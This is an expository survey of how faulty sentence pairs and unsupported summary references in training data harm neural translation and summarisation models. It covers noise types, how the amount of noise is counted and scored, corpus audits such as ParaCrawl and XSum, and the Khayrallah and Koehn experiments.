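# How noise in training data affects neural translation and summarisation models

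## What training noise is and how its effect is measured

Neural machine translation uses neural networks to turn text in one language into text in another, and neural summarisation uses similar networks to shorten a long text. Both kinds of model learn from pairs of texts, either a sentence and its translation or an article and its summary. The text that goes into the model is the source side, and the text the model should learn to produce is the target side. A good system needs millions of pairs, far more than translators can be commissioned to write, so developers add text from the web. Software finds pages that seem to be translations of each other and matches their sentences. The websites contain errors and the software makes mistakes, which leaves faulty source–target pairs in the training data, known as training noise.

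How much harm the faults do depends on their kind and number. The measured harm also depends, more than one might expect, on how experimenters count the faults and what they compare the noisy model with.

### One pair, several faults

The table shows a correct training pair for a German-to-English translation system, followed by versions of it with one fault each.

| Fault | Source side | Target side |
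|---|---|---|
| None | Der Ausschuss hat den Bericht gestern angenommen. | The committee adopted the report yesterday. |
| Misspelled source | Der Aussschuss hat den Berciht gestern angenommen. | The committee adopted the report yesterday. |
| Misordered target | Der Ausschuss hat den Bericht gestern angenommen. | report the yesterday committee adopted The. |
| Copied target | Der Ausschuss hat den Bericht gestern angenommen. | Der Ausschuss hat den Bericht gestern angenommen. |
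| Wrong-language target | Der Ausschuss hat den Bericht gestern angenommen. | La commission a adopté le rapport hier. |
| Misaligned pair | Der Ausschuss hat den Bericht gestern angenommen. | Fishing quotas will stay the same next year. |

Misaligned pairs occur when the matching software pairs two sentences that are each fine alone but don't translate each other. Copied targets come from half-translated sites whose menus and copyright notices stay in the original language. Wrong-language targets appear when the crawl includes a page in a third language. Fully random word order is rarer in real data, and researchers use it as an extreme version of clumsy text such as old machine translation.

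Most experimenters make noisy sentence pairs instead of collecting them. They largely follow the recipes in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018), such as shuffling the sentences on one side of a clean corpus or copying one side onto the other. *Detecting Various Types of Noise for Neural Machine Translation* (Herold, Rosendahl and colleagues, 2022) adds a recipe that deletes the second half of the target sentence to imitate undertranslation, where the target covers only part of the source.

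Synthetic noise has the advantage that the experimenter knows which pairs are bad. It is also more clear-cut than real noise. The annotation scheme in *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (2025) has a class for untranslated text that includes partial copies as well as whole ones. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) call a target a copy when the words it shares with the source make up at least half of all the distinct words in the two sentences, excluding punctuation and numbers. Some identical pairs are not errors. Khayrallah and Koehn point out that a list of country names may look much the same in both languages.

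Summarisation data has a particular fault, the unsupported reference, which is a target containing statements its source does not support. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reprints an example from XLSum, a collection of news summaries in 44 languages. The article reports that managers at Alliance Boots blamed job cuts on falling demand for products made for other companies, that the posts would go over two years, and that the division involved employed 1,200 people. The summary reads: "About 200 posts are to go at the Boots site in Nottingham." The reprinted passage mentions neither the number 200 nor Nottingham. The summary may well be true, but a model cannot get it from that text, and from many such pairs it can learn to supply figures and places that the source does not contain. Translation data has milder cases. In one from the same paper, the source lists four pieces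 of software and the target lists five.

A misspelling in a training pair is training noise, and its effect on the trained system is usually measured on clean test sentences. Research on input noise instead tests whether a finished system can cope with errors in the text it is given, such as a user's misspelling. Deliberate poisoning, where an attacker plants training pairs to make a model misbehave in a chosen way, is a separate subject.

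### What the model learns from a pair

The classic translation model is an encoder–decoder network. The encoder turns the source into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or a fragment of one). The decoder then produces the target one token at a time. At each step it combines the source vectors into a weighted sum, an operation called attention, takes in the previous target tokens, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, the previous target tokens come from the training pair, not from the model's own predictions.

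Maximum-likelihood training (MLE), the standard objective, adjusts the network so as to raise the probability of each target token in the data. For a source x and a target y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss to minimise is

L(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), with t running from 1 to T,

averaged over the pairs in the corpus.

Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of the correct translation above. The loss on that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If the target is instead a copy of the source, its first token is "Der", and if the model gives "Der" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. The loss is calculated the same way for faulty and correct pairs, so training shifts the parameters to make "Der" more likely.

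Li and colleagues trace the weakness to the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. For a single token the gradient is −∇p/p. A small p in the denominator means a large update, and wrong tokens tend to be the ones with a small p. (The effect does level off. In a network whose last layer is a softmax, ∇p shrinks along with p, and the pull on the output scores cannot pass a fixed size. But a token the model finds improbable still pulls much harder than one it already predicts well.)

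The sum runs over target tokens only, so faults in the source and target affect training differently. A misspelled source changes the model's input, but the model is still trained to produce good English. With a faulty target, the model is trained to produce the fault itself. The fault can also affect later predictions, because each target token becomes part of the context for the next one. With the misordered target in the table, for example, the decoder has to predict "yesterday" after "report the".

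Most large language models are decoder-only. They have no separate encoder, so the source and target form one sequence, a prompt followed by its completion, and the network predicts each token from everything before it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 this way on translation and two other tasks, computing the loss only on the completion tokens. The formula above applies unchanged in this case, with the prompt as x. In plain pretraining, x is empty and every token counts towards the loss, so a fault anywhere in the text is a target-side fault.

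### From probabilities to scores

A trained model outputs probabilities, and a search procedure uses them to produce a sentence. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial outputs at each step and extends them. With k = 1 it becomes greedy search, which takes the most likely token at each step. Ott and colleagues use k = 5 unless they say otherwise. Papers should always report k with a noise result, because the same model trained on noisy data can produce very different output with a narrow beam and a wide one.

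BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. It does not measure meaning, so a valid translation can score low if its wording differs from the reference. In one example from Ott and colleagues, the French reference for "this election" is "cette élection" and the model produced "ce choix". Both are valid, but "élection" is feminine and "choix" is masculine, so every word that agrees with the noun also changes, which lowers the score further. On 500 English–French sentences, the same system's output scored 41.6 against one reference and 81.5 against ten. A BLEU score is therefore informative only when compared with another score on the same test set with the same references.

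ROUGE is a similar measure for summaries. It counts the overlap between a generated summary and a reference summary in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed (ROUGE-L). Because ROUGE compares the output with the reference and not with the article, it cannot distinguish supported statements from invented ones. This limits its use in studying references that contain unsupported statements.

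Scores from learned metrics agree better with human judgments. COMET, a widely used learned metric, is a multilingual language model fine-tuned on human quality ratings. It takes the source, the output and the reference and returns a score, normally between 0 and 1. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on bad output in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. For English to German, a real system scored 0.837, an empty line 0.335, and unrelated German sentences with their words shuffled 0.244. For English to Russian, the correct output scored 0.853 and a translation into Ukrainian 0.797. A translation into Chinese scored 0.536, higher than fluent but unrelated Russian (0.463). Using COMET alone would therefore understate the effect of wrong-language targets in training data. Zouhar and colleagues advise running language identification first, giving zero to output in the wrong language,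 and checking the result against a metric like BLEU.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) requires no search. It is the training loss computed on held-out text, the average of −log p over the tokens, and lower is better. It is quick to compute, but it measures the probability the model assigns to a given reference, and the model's own output can differ a good deal from that reference.

### Counting the noise

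Researchers measure the amount of noise in two ways, which can give different enough figures to mislead readers. The added-noise ratio, r, is the number of noisy pairs added divided by the number of clean pairs. The noise share, e, is the number of noisy pairs divided by the total number of pairs. The two are related by e = r/(1+r) and r = e/(1−e).

If an experimenter adds 500,000 noisy pairs to a million clean ones, the added noise is 50%, but the noise share is 33% (500,000 out of 1.5 million). Adding 100% gives a share of 50%, so an experiment with "100% noise" still has one clean pair for every noisy one. The two figures are close when little noise is added (10% added is a 9% share). *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* corrupts 40% of a fixed set, which gives the same ratio of noisy to clean data as adding 67% noise. That is more than Li and colleagues used, since they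 added at most 50%.

### Adding, replacing and scaling

To test whether merging a clean corpus with a doubtful one hurts quality, researchers keep the clean corpus whole and add noisy pairs to it. Khayrallah and Koehn added noise equal to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of a German–English corpus of about 83 million tokens per language, and Li and colleagues used this method with a million English–French pairs. Because no clean pairs are removed, a fall in quality comes from the noise, provided training runs long enough. Khayrallah and Koehn trained each model until its loss on a development set converged.

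Replacing good pairs with bad ones is closer to the situation of someone whose only corpus is partly bad. With a fixed probability, Ott and colleagues replaced each target with a copy of its source, so the corpus kept its size while the number of good pairs fell. This mixes the effect of adding bad pairs with the effect of losing good ones, and the loss alone may hurt a model trained on a small corpus. Theirs had about 270,000 pairs, which is small for translation. An extra run on only the remaining clean pairs would separate the two effects.

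Adding noise to a corpus also changes how often the model trains on the clean data. If the number of training steps stays fixed, doubling the corpus with noise halves the number of times the model trains on each clean pair. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, avoid this by multiplying the amount of training by 1+r, where r is the ratio of noisy to clean data, so that exposure to clean data stays constant. They trained a small GPT-2 language model from scratch and replaced target tokens with random ones from the vocabulary until half were wrong. NLL on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 with scaled training and to 3.65 on a fixed budget. Halving the exposure to clean data apparently mattered much less than the noise itself. The comparison is not exact, though, because with this much noise the scaled run would not converge at the normal batch size,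 and Peng and Jin had to use batches twelve times as large.

Scaling can also make noise look slightly helpful when it would be mildly harmful on a fixed compute budget. In the same work, an image classifier reached 74.8% accuracy with half its training labels wrong, against 73.8% with clean labels. Peng and Jin attribute the gain to the extra compute, and accuracy fell to 71.1% when the budget was fixed.

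The rise in GPT-2's NLL, which Peng and Jin call modest, doubles the perplexity (e to the power of the NLL, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among) from about 18 to about 36. But simple arithmetic predicts a rise of about this size. If half the target tokens are random, a model that fits the data perfectly spreads half its probability over random tokens. This halves the probability of each sensible token, which raises the NLL by at most ln 2, or 0.69. In general, with r random tokens per clean token, the rise is at most ln(1+r). The observed rise was 0.72, so most of it probably comes from probability set aside for the noise. The model's ranking of the sensible tokens may have hardly changed, in which case its greedy output would be nearly as good as before. This applies only to random noise, because no single wrong token gets much probability. Copied targets are different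 because they put all the wrong probability on one specific sentence.

### Three measures and what each one hides

The most direct measure is how far the MLE model's score falls below its score when trained on clean data. When Li and colleagues added 50% copied targets, MLE fell 7.9 points, from 36.5 BLEU to 28.6. That is about a fifth of this system's clean score, but the same drop would be half of a weak system's. Scores also vary somewhat by chance. For example, the MLE model scored 30.6 with 30% copies added and 31.0 with 40%. The extra copies are unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few tenths between single runs probably mean little.

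Papers that propose a remedy usually report the gap between the remedy and the MLE baseline, which is the same model trained on the same noisy data with the standard objective. Error Norm Truncation, the remedy of Li and colleagues, skips tokens where the model confidently predicts something else. At 50% added copies it scored 32.4, which is 3.8 above the baseline. The gap does not show how much damage remains. The remedy was 4.3 points below its own score on clean data and had recovered only about half of the lost points. The gap also tends to widen as the baseline score falls, so remedies look best at the heaviest noise level. At 10% added copies the same method scored 33.3 against 34.9 for MLE, so the standard objective would have been the better choice for that corpus.

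The remaining measure is how much the remedy lowers the score when the training data is clean. A method that discards suspicious tokens will discard some good ones, and people who do not know how noisy their data is need to know how much harm this does. In this experiment the score did not fall. With no noise added, the remedy scored 36.7 and MLE scored 36.5, a difference well within chance. Large corpora generally contain some faults even when they are called "clean", so a remedy can gain by removing those faults and lose by discarding good tokens, and the single score shows only the balance.

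All three measures rely on an average over a test set, which can hide rare but complete failures. Khayrallah and Koehn added German–French pairs to their German–English corpus. With 100% added, 6.7% of the 3,004 output sentences, about 200, came out in French. BLEU fell from 27.2 to 25.0, a loss that could also have come from a slight drop in quality across all sentences. With 20% added, BLEU fell by half a point and about 50 sentences were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn found the French sentences by checking the output by hand, and could not have identified them from the BLEU scores alone.

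## Audits of real corpora: how much noise there is

Researchers usually estimate how noisy a corpus is by reading a random sample and labelling what is wrong with each pair. The work is slow and is best done by people who know both languages, so samples are small, often 100 or 200 pairs from a corpus of millions.

### Crawled translation pairs

Khayrallah and Koehn read 200 German–English sentence pairs from the unfiltered 2016 version of ParaCrawl, a project that collects translations from multilingual websites. They accepted 23% of the pairs and found 41% misaligned. Another 23% had text in the wrong language (10% had German on both sides, 10% had English on both sides, and 3% involved a third language). In 4% the two sides were identical, 6% were fragments of five tokens or fewer, and 2% were junk such as HTML or JavaScript.

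These figures are rough because the sample has only 200 pairs. The 4% is eight pairs, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The effect of a fault also depends on which side it is on. A German-to-English model trained on this data would learn to output German from the 10% of pairs with German on both sides and from any identical pairs in German, which together make up to 14% of the data. The pairs with English on both sides have the wrong input language but an English target.

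*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) covered far more languages. Its 51 volunteers labelled about 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five public collections, three of which contain translation pairs. The audit concentrated on the smallest languages in each collection. The researchers asked the volunteers to forgive minor mistakes, so the shares of correct pairs are if anything too high. Even so, 15 of the 205 samples contained no correct sentence.

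The faults differed by collection. In CCAligned, which comes from the public web archive Common Crawl, 31% of the sampled pairs contained something that was not language. In WikiMatrix, 68% of the sampled pairs were misaligned. WikiMatrix matches sentences from Wikipedia articles in different languages, and these articles often cover the same subject without being translations of each other. For example, an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK is paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

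van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Beyond A Glance*, hired professional annotators to label 200 pairs per language from each of four corpora, in up to eleven European languages. They gave near misses like the prime ministers a label of their own, "replaced content", and another label to pairs where one side lacks a substantial part of the other. They accepted any reasonable translation, even an imperfect one. The best corpus was MaCoCu, a European crawl, with 64% acceptable pairs. The worst was CCMatrix, with 31%.

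| Corpus | Audit | Sample | Acceptable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaCrawl, raw | Khayrallah and Koehn | 200 pairs, one language pair | 23% |
| ParaCrawl v7.1 | Kreutzer and colleagues | 2,214 pairs, 21 language pairs | 76% (83% weighted by corpus size) |
| CCAligned | Kreutzer and colleagues | 8,037 pairs, 65 language pairs | 29% (54% weighted) |
| WikiMatrix | Kreutzer and colleagues | 1,997 pairs, 20 language pairs | 24% (51% weighted) |
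| MaCoCu | van Noord and colleagues | 200 pairs per language | 64% |
| CCMatrix | van Noord and colleagues | 200 pairs per language | 31% |

Official documents are much cleaner, because their structure makes it easy to match a text with its translation. *UPRPRC* (2025) reports alignment accuracies between 94% and 99% for a corpus of United Nations documents, as judged by three language models.

### Copied targets

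Copied targets are much rarer than misaligned pairs in most corpora. Ott and colleagues used a program to count copies, so they could check whole training sets instead of a sample. Copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of pairs in the English–German and English–French data for the 2014 Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT'14), a yearly translation competition. The English–French set has 35.5 million pairs, so it contains roughly 400,000 copies or more.

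Their rule, a word overlap of at least half, is approximate. Suppose the source and target have ten distinct words each. If seven are the same, the overlap is 7 out of 13, or 54%, and the pair counts as a copy. If six are the same, the overlap is 6 out of 14, or 43%, and the pair counts as a translation although more than half of it is untranslated. The rule also counts a correct translation as a copy if it consists mostly of names.

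Kreutzer and colleagues had no label for copies and would normally have marked a copied target as "wrong language". That label applied to 3.4% of the ParaCrawl pairs and 9.4% of the CCAligned pairs, so these figures are probably upper limits on the share of copies.

Some corpora are far worse. In JW300, a collection of text from jw.org, Kreutzer and colleagues found that 48 of the 417 language codes stood for sign languages. The text under those codes was in another language, mostly English or Spanish, and the "English–Zambian Sign Language" part paired English with itself. The researchers attributed this to web pages with embedded sign language videos.

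Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, found a milder case in data that volunteers had translated by hand. They audited the text available in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, by having a native speaker label 100 examples per corpus. In translations of the game Minecraft, 28% of the Italian–Lombard pairs were wrong, mostly because the Lombard side was still in Italian. When the source is also Italian, the target is in effect a copy of it.

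### Small languages and pretraining text

The weighted figures in the table are higher because larger corpora are cleaner. In all five collections, Kreutzer and colleagues found that the share of correct sentences rose with corpus size (rank correlations from 0.37 to 0.66). A developer who looks only at German or French will therefore miss most of the problem.

The Lombard–English part of NLLB, a very large mined collection, is an extreme case. It has 8.7 million pairs, and 99% of the sampled pairs were unusable. OLDI Seed, a hand-made training set, has only 6,193 pairs, but 99% of those sampled were good. If the samples are representative, NLLB still has more good pairs (about 87,000), but someone would have to find them among millions of bad ones.

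Large language models learn mostly from single documents instead of pairs, and auditors of that text look for other faults. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus of 30 trillion tokens. Fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 of its documents in each of 23 languages. For most languages, no more than 3% of documents were in the wrong language, but about 70% of those labelled Bosnian were, most of them Serbian. Leftover menus, truncated text and similar defects affected at most 3% of the German documents and around half of the Japanese ones. Signoroni and Rychlý checked the Lombard part of the same release and found 12% of it correct. Much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese.

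Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had a language model search the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus, for suspicious patterns and write a database query for each one. A native speaker then labelled a sample of the documents that each query matched. A network of machine-generated pages on free hosting sites made up 5.3% of all documents and 12.3% of all words. Czech text mislabelled as Slovak came to 0.12%. The queries give exact counts for the patterns searched for, but no estimate of the total noise. One of the seven findings was a suspected machine-translated content farm making up 0.28% of the corpus. The team kept it only as an unconfirmed candidate because the native speaker found just 7% of the sampled documents defective.

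### Machine-translated text

Machine-translated text is hard to identify in a corpus because a fluent sentence gives little sign of how it was produced. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for indirect evidence by grouping 6.4 billion sentences from CCMatrix into sets of mutual translations. They found that 57% of the sentences belonged to sets spanning three or more languages. An automatic quality score fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. They concluded that machines had produced most of the translations in the larger sets, which make up much of the data in small languages. The sets averaged 8.6 languages for the ten smallest languages and 4.0 for the ten largest.

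This is good evidence that there is a lot of machine translation on the web, but it doesn't give a percentage, and the crawls date from 2017 to 2020. Detectors don't provide one either. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 whether English sentences from EU legislation had been translated by a person or a machine. The models flagged 16–23% of the machine translations and 26–32% of the human ones as machine-translated, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence of a human translator. They did better in Spanish. Classifiers trained for the task worked well on translation systems they had seen in training but missed many more translations from new systems.

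### Summaries with unsupported statements

The best-known figure for summarisation comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They drew 500 articles at random from the test portion of XSum, a set of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Three trained annotators marked every part of each reference summary that the article did not support. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one of the same words. Requiring only two annotators to agree could only have raised the figure.

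This happens because the dataset uses the journalist's introductory sentence as the reference summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. One reference mentions the 2016 London mayoral election, for example, although the article never gives the year. The annotators found added information in 73.1% of the references, and in 7.4% they found information from the article combined in a way that the article does not support. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the references were factual and did not check them.

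The 76.9% is not comparable with the 41% of misaligned pairs in ParaCrawl. The 41% are pairs whose sentences are not translations of each other, while a summary counts towards the 76.9% if it contains a single unsupported year, even if every other word is correct. The 76.9% also applies only to XSum. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that similar doubts about other summarisation datasets have led several groups to have people check the references instead of assuming they are perfect.

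### How far the rates can be trusted

Even professional annotators disagree a lot. *Human evaluation of web-crawled parallel corpora for machine translation* (Ramírez-Sánchez, Bañón and colleagues, 2022) reports on ParaCrawl's own checks, in which translators labelled 1,000 or 2,000 sentence pairs per language pair. In one round, two translators labelled each sample. For Italian, one judged 14% of the pairs valid and the other 65%. For Czech, one called 36% misaligned and the other none, but the second labelled half of the pairs "free translation", a label the first used for 1%. The team found the results inconclusive and gave up on further rounds.

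Kreutzer and colleagues compared how people who knew a language and people who didn't labelled lines from CCAligned. The two groups agreed 79% of the time on whether a line was correct and 66% of the time on which of six labels it deserved. The total share of bad pairs is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type, which is needed to predict the damage to a model.

Noise rates also depend on the software that built the corpus. The acceptable share of ParaCrawl rose from 23% in its raw form to 76% in version 7.1, although the second audit, by Kreutzer and colleagues, covered different languages and counted short fragments as acceptable. MaCoCu allows a cleaner comparison because its makers processed the same crawled pages twice. The second version used a different language identifier and a more precise tool for matching documents. It kept 1.5 million Turkish pairs, down from 3.8 million,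 and van Noord and colleagues found it clearly better. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER, the matching tool behind CCMatrix, CCAligned and WikiMatrix, scores machine translations about three points higher than human ones, so corpora mined with it may contain a higher proportion of machine translation than the web does.

### From noise rates to damage

An error rate doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. Adding raw ParaCrawl to a clean corpus badly damaged a translation system, but the audit alone cannot show whether the 41% of pairs that were misaligned or the 4% that were identical were responsible. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with a multilingual translation model's scores for 21 languages. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the two multiplied together. This suggests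 that the number of good pairs matters most, but 21 languages is a small sample, and languages differ in many other ways.

Experiments with artificial noise can isolate each type of noise, but often at rates that real corpora don't have. The copied targets that Khayrallah and Koehn added made up about 5% to 50% of the training data, while the measured share in WMT'14 was at most 2%. An equal mix of raw ParaCrawl and clean data would also contain about 2% identical pairs. For misalignment, the real rate can be higher than the experimental one. The heaviest setting in the same experiments had one misaligned pair for each clean one, while the average WikiMatrix sample had almost three for each correct one.

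Artificial noise is also more completely mismatched than real noise. Shuffling one side of a corpus produces pairs with nothing in common. A matching tool picks sentences because they are similar, so it produces pairs like the one with the two prime ministers, where most of the sentence is right but the names are wrong.

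## Experiments that add one kind of noise to translation data

Khayrallah and Koehn added each kind of noise separately to their clean German–English corpus and trained a new system on each mixture. Researchers still cite the results when they say which noise is worst. Herold and colleagues, for example, adopted the ranking in 2022 without training any translation systems to check it. Experiments with newer models support only part of the ranking.

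### The 2018 experiment

The clean corpus consisted of European Parliament proceedings, EU press releases and news commentary. Khayrallah and Koehn trained two systems on every mixture and tested them on news articles. The neural system was a small recurrent encoder–decoder with attention. A recurrent network processes a sentence one token after another. The Transformer has since replaced this design; it processes all the source tokens in parallel and relies on attention throughout.

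The other system used the older phrase-based statistical method. Software lines up the words of each training pair, lists the short phrases that correspond, and counts how often each German phrase matches each English one. To translate a sentence, the system combines phrases from this list. A separate language model, built from counts of English word sequences, favours combinations that read naturally.

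Khayrallah and Koehn made several kinds of noise from the clean corpus itself. They misaligned sentence pairs, shuffled the words within each sentence on either the source or the target side, and paired German sentences with themselves (copied targets) or English sentences with themselves. With 100% copied targets, the system therefore trains on every German sentence twice, once with its translation and once with itself.

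The remaining types needed outside data. A collection of EU publications supplied French–English pairs (wrong source language) and German–French pairs (wrong target language). To imitate adding a bilingual dictionary, they collected pairs of at most two or at most five words from sources such as medicine descriptions, film subtitles and software menus. The last type was raw web data, the same unfiltered 2016 ParaCrawl that they had audited.

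On clean data, the neural system scored 27.2 BLEU and the statistical system scored 24.0. The table shows the neural system's score for each amount of added noise, and at 100% it also shows the change from 27.2 in brackets. The last column shows the statistical system's score at 100% and its change from 24.0.

| Noise added | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | Statistical, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
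| Copied target (German on both sides) | 17.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 (−24.0) | 21.1 (−2.9) |
| Raw crawl | 27.4 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 20.9 | 17.3 (−9.9) | 25.2 (+1.2) |
| French target | 26.7 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 26.2 | 25.0 (−2.2) | 23.4 (−0.6) |
| Misaligned pairs | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 25.3 (−1.9) | 23.4 (−0.6) |
| Misordered source | 26.9 | 26.6 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 25.5 (−1.7) | 23.7 (−0.3) |
| Misordered target | 27.0 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.1 (−1.1) | 22.9 (−1.1) |
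| French source | 26.9 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 (−0.4) | 23.8 (−0.2) |
| English on both sides | 27.2 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.9 (−0.3) | 23.5 (−0.5) |
| Pairs of up to 2 words | 27.1 | 26.5 | 26.7 | – | – | – |
| Pairs of up to 5 words | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 26.6 | – | – |

(For 5% copied targets, the published table gives a loss of 9.8, but 27.2 minus 17.6 is 9.6, the figure in the paper's text.)

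### Type matters more than amount

Adding 5% misaligned sentence pairs lowered the neural system's score by 0.7 points, and adding 100% lowered it by 1.9. Adding 5% pairs whose target was a copy of the source lowered it by 9.6 points, because the system learned to repeat its input instead of translating it.

Apart from copies and the raw crawl, no type of noise lowered the score by more than 2.2 points. The order among the milder types is uncertain because Khayrallah and Koehn report one score per setting, with no repeated runs. The scores also vary in ways that the noise cannot explain. With misordered targets, the system scored 26.4 at 20% noise and 26.7 at 50%. The gap between French targets (−2.2) and misaligned pairs (−1.9) is no larger than that, so it is weak evidence that French targets do more harm.

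The figure for French targets may also be too low for a reason other than chance. Khayrallah and Koehn were surprised that only 6.7% of the output was in French at the 100% noise level. They attributed this to subject matter, because the French pairs came from EU publications and the test sentences looked more like the clean data. Wrong-language targets on the same topics as the test set would probably do more harm. The French output also accounts for most of the loss, about 1.8 of the 2.2 BLEU points if it earned no credit at all.

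Short pairs did little harm. Adding pairs of up to five words raised the score by 0.8 at the 20% level and lowered it by 0.6 at 50%. The drop may come from repetition. The collection held only about 15 million tokens per language, so Khayrallah and Koehn had to duplicate it, and at 50% the system trained on each pair nearly three times.

### Source-side and target-side faults

At the 100% level, copying the German source to the target side lowered the score by 24.0 points, while putting English on both sides lowered it by 0.3. A French target lowered it by 2.2 points and a French source by 0.4. Pairs with a faulty source still train the system to write English, and their inputs don't resemble the German sentences in the test set. Khayrallah and Koehn describe earlier work in which Currey and colleagues deliberately put English text on both sides and improved translation for some language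 pairs.

Misordered words are an exception, because scrambling the source lowered the score more (1.7 points at 100%) than scrambling the target (1.1). At lower levels the source-side loss is equal or at most 0.2 points larger, so the exception depends mostly on one pair of runs. There is still a plausible explanation, which Khayrallah and Koehn don't test. A scrambled target can start with any word of the sentence, so the probability of a wrong first word is spread over many options and the normal first word remains the best guess. A scrambled source trains the encoder to rely less on German word order, which it needs to work out who did what.

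Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, compared source noise with target noise in the training data of an English-to-German Transformer. They changed 10% of the characters to random ones, deleted 15% of the words, and mismatched 10% of the sentence pairs, adding noise to one side at a time. Target noise was clearly worse. At a million sentence pairs, their fitted curves gave a test loss of about 2.0 for clean data, 2.3 for source noise and 3.0 for target noise.

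The loss probably exaggerates the difference in translation quality. When one character in ten is random, about four in ten five-letter words contain an error. As with Peng and Jin's random tokens, much of the rise in loss may only reflect the probability the model assigns to noise. Bansal and colleagues found that BLEU tracks the loss closely, but in models trained without added noise.

### Why the statistical system lost so little

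The phrase-based system lost less than the neural one in nearly every row of the results table. With 50% copied targets, its score fell by 0.6 points, while the neural system almost stopped translating. Khayrallah and Koehn did not explain this difference, but the phrase-based system's design may be the reason. A mismatched pair adds a few odd entries to a very long list of phrases, and good entries with higher counts outweigh them. The developers also tune the weight of each component on a separate set of good translations.

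The statistical system did no better than the neural system on misordered targets. Both lost 1.1 points at 100%, and the statistical system lost more at 50% (0.8 against 0.5). Khayrallah and Koehn built its language model from the target side of each mixture, so the scrambled English entered the counts of word sequences that the system uses to judge fluency.

The raw crawl improved the statistical system at every level. At 50%, the statistical system scored 24.8 against the neural system's 20.9, although it had started three points behind. The crawl evidently contained useful translations, and the neural system lost more from the bad pairs than it gained from the good ones.

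### What made the raw crawl so harmful

Adding as much raw crawl as clean data (100%) lowered the neural system's score by 9.9 points, more than four times the loss from any single noise type except copied targets. The audit and the single-type experiments together suggest that copied text caused most of this loss. At 100%, each fault's share of the crawl is also its ratio to the clean data. Misaligned pairs made up 41% of the crawl, and adding 50% misaligned pairs lowered the score by 1.1 points. About 3% of the crawl involved a third language, and adding 5% of pairs with French targets lowered the score by 0.5. Identical pairs made up 4%, and adding 5% of pairs with copied targets lowered it by 9.6, almost as much as the raw crawl did.

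The results with smaller amounts of raw crawl data also fit this. At 50% raw crawl, the identical pairs equal about 2% of the clean data, and the system lost 6.3 points. At 20%, they equal less than 1%, and it lost 2.5 points. The 10% of pairs with German on both sides would add to the effect, since many may be near-copies and all of them train the system to write German.

This estimate is uncertain. The audit sample was small, some of its identical pairs may have been English or lists of names, and copied menu items are short, so they make up a smaller share of the tokens than of the pairs. The faults could also make each other worse, which experiments on one fault at a time would not show. Removing the identical and German–German pairs from the crawl and training again would show whether the estimate is right. If it is, nearly all the damage should disappear.

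Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Microsoft's Submission to the WMT2018 News Translation Task*, did find that raw ParaCrawl hurt a small recurrent model, working in the opposite direction, from English to German. Adding all 32 million ParaCrawl pairs lowered BLEU by 2.5 points. When he scored the pairs for quality and kept only the best 8 million, BLEU rose by 1.4 points instead. His filter removed every kind of bad pair at once, so the experiment doesn't show which kind did the harm.

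### Repeating the test with Transformers

A year later, Junczys-Dowmunt (2019), in *Microsoft Translator at WMT 2019*, trained a Transformer on data that included unfiltered ParaCrawl and no longer saw the severe damage. Filtering raised the score only slightly, from 38.2 to 39.0. *Cued@wmt19* (2019), which describes Cambridge University's entry in the same competition, reports that Transformers gained from ParaCrawl even without filtering.

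Junczys-Dowmunt credits a cleaner release of ParaCrawl for the difference between his 2018 and 2019 results. But he also switched from a recurrent model to a Transformer, so either change could be the reason.

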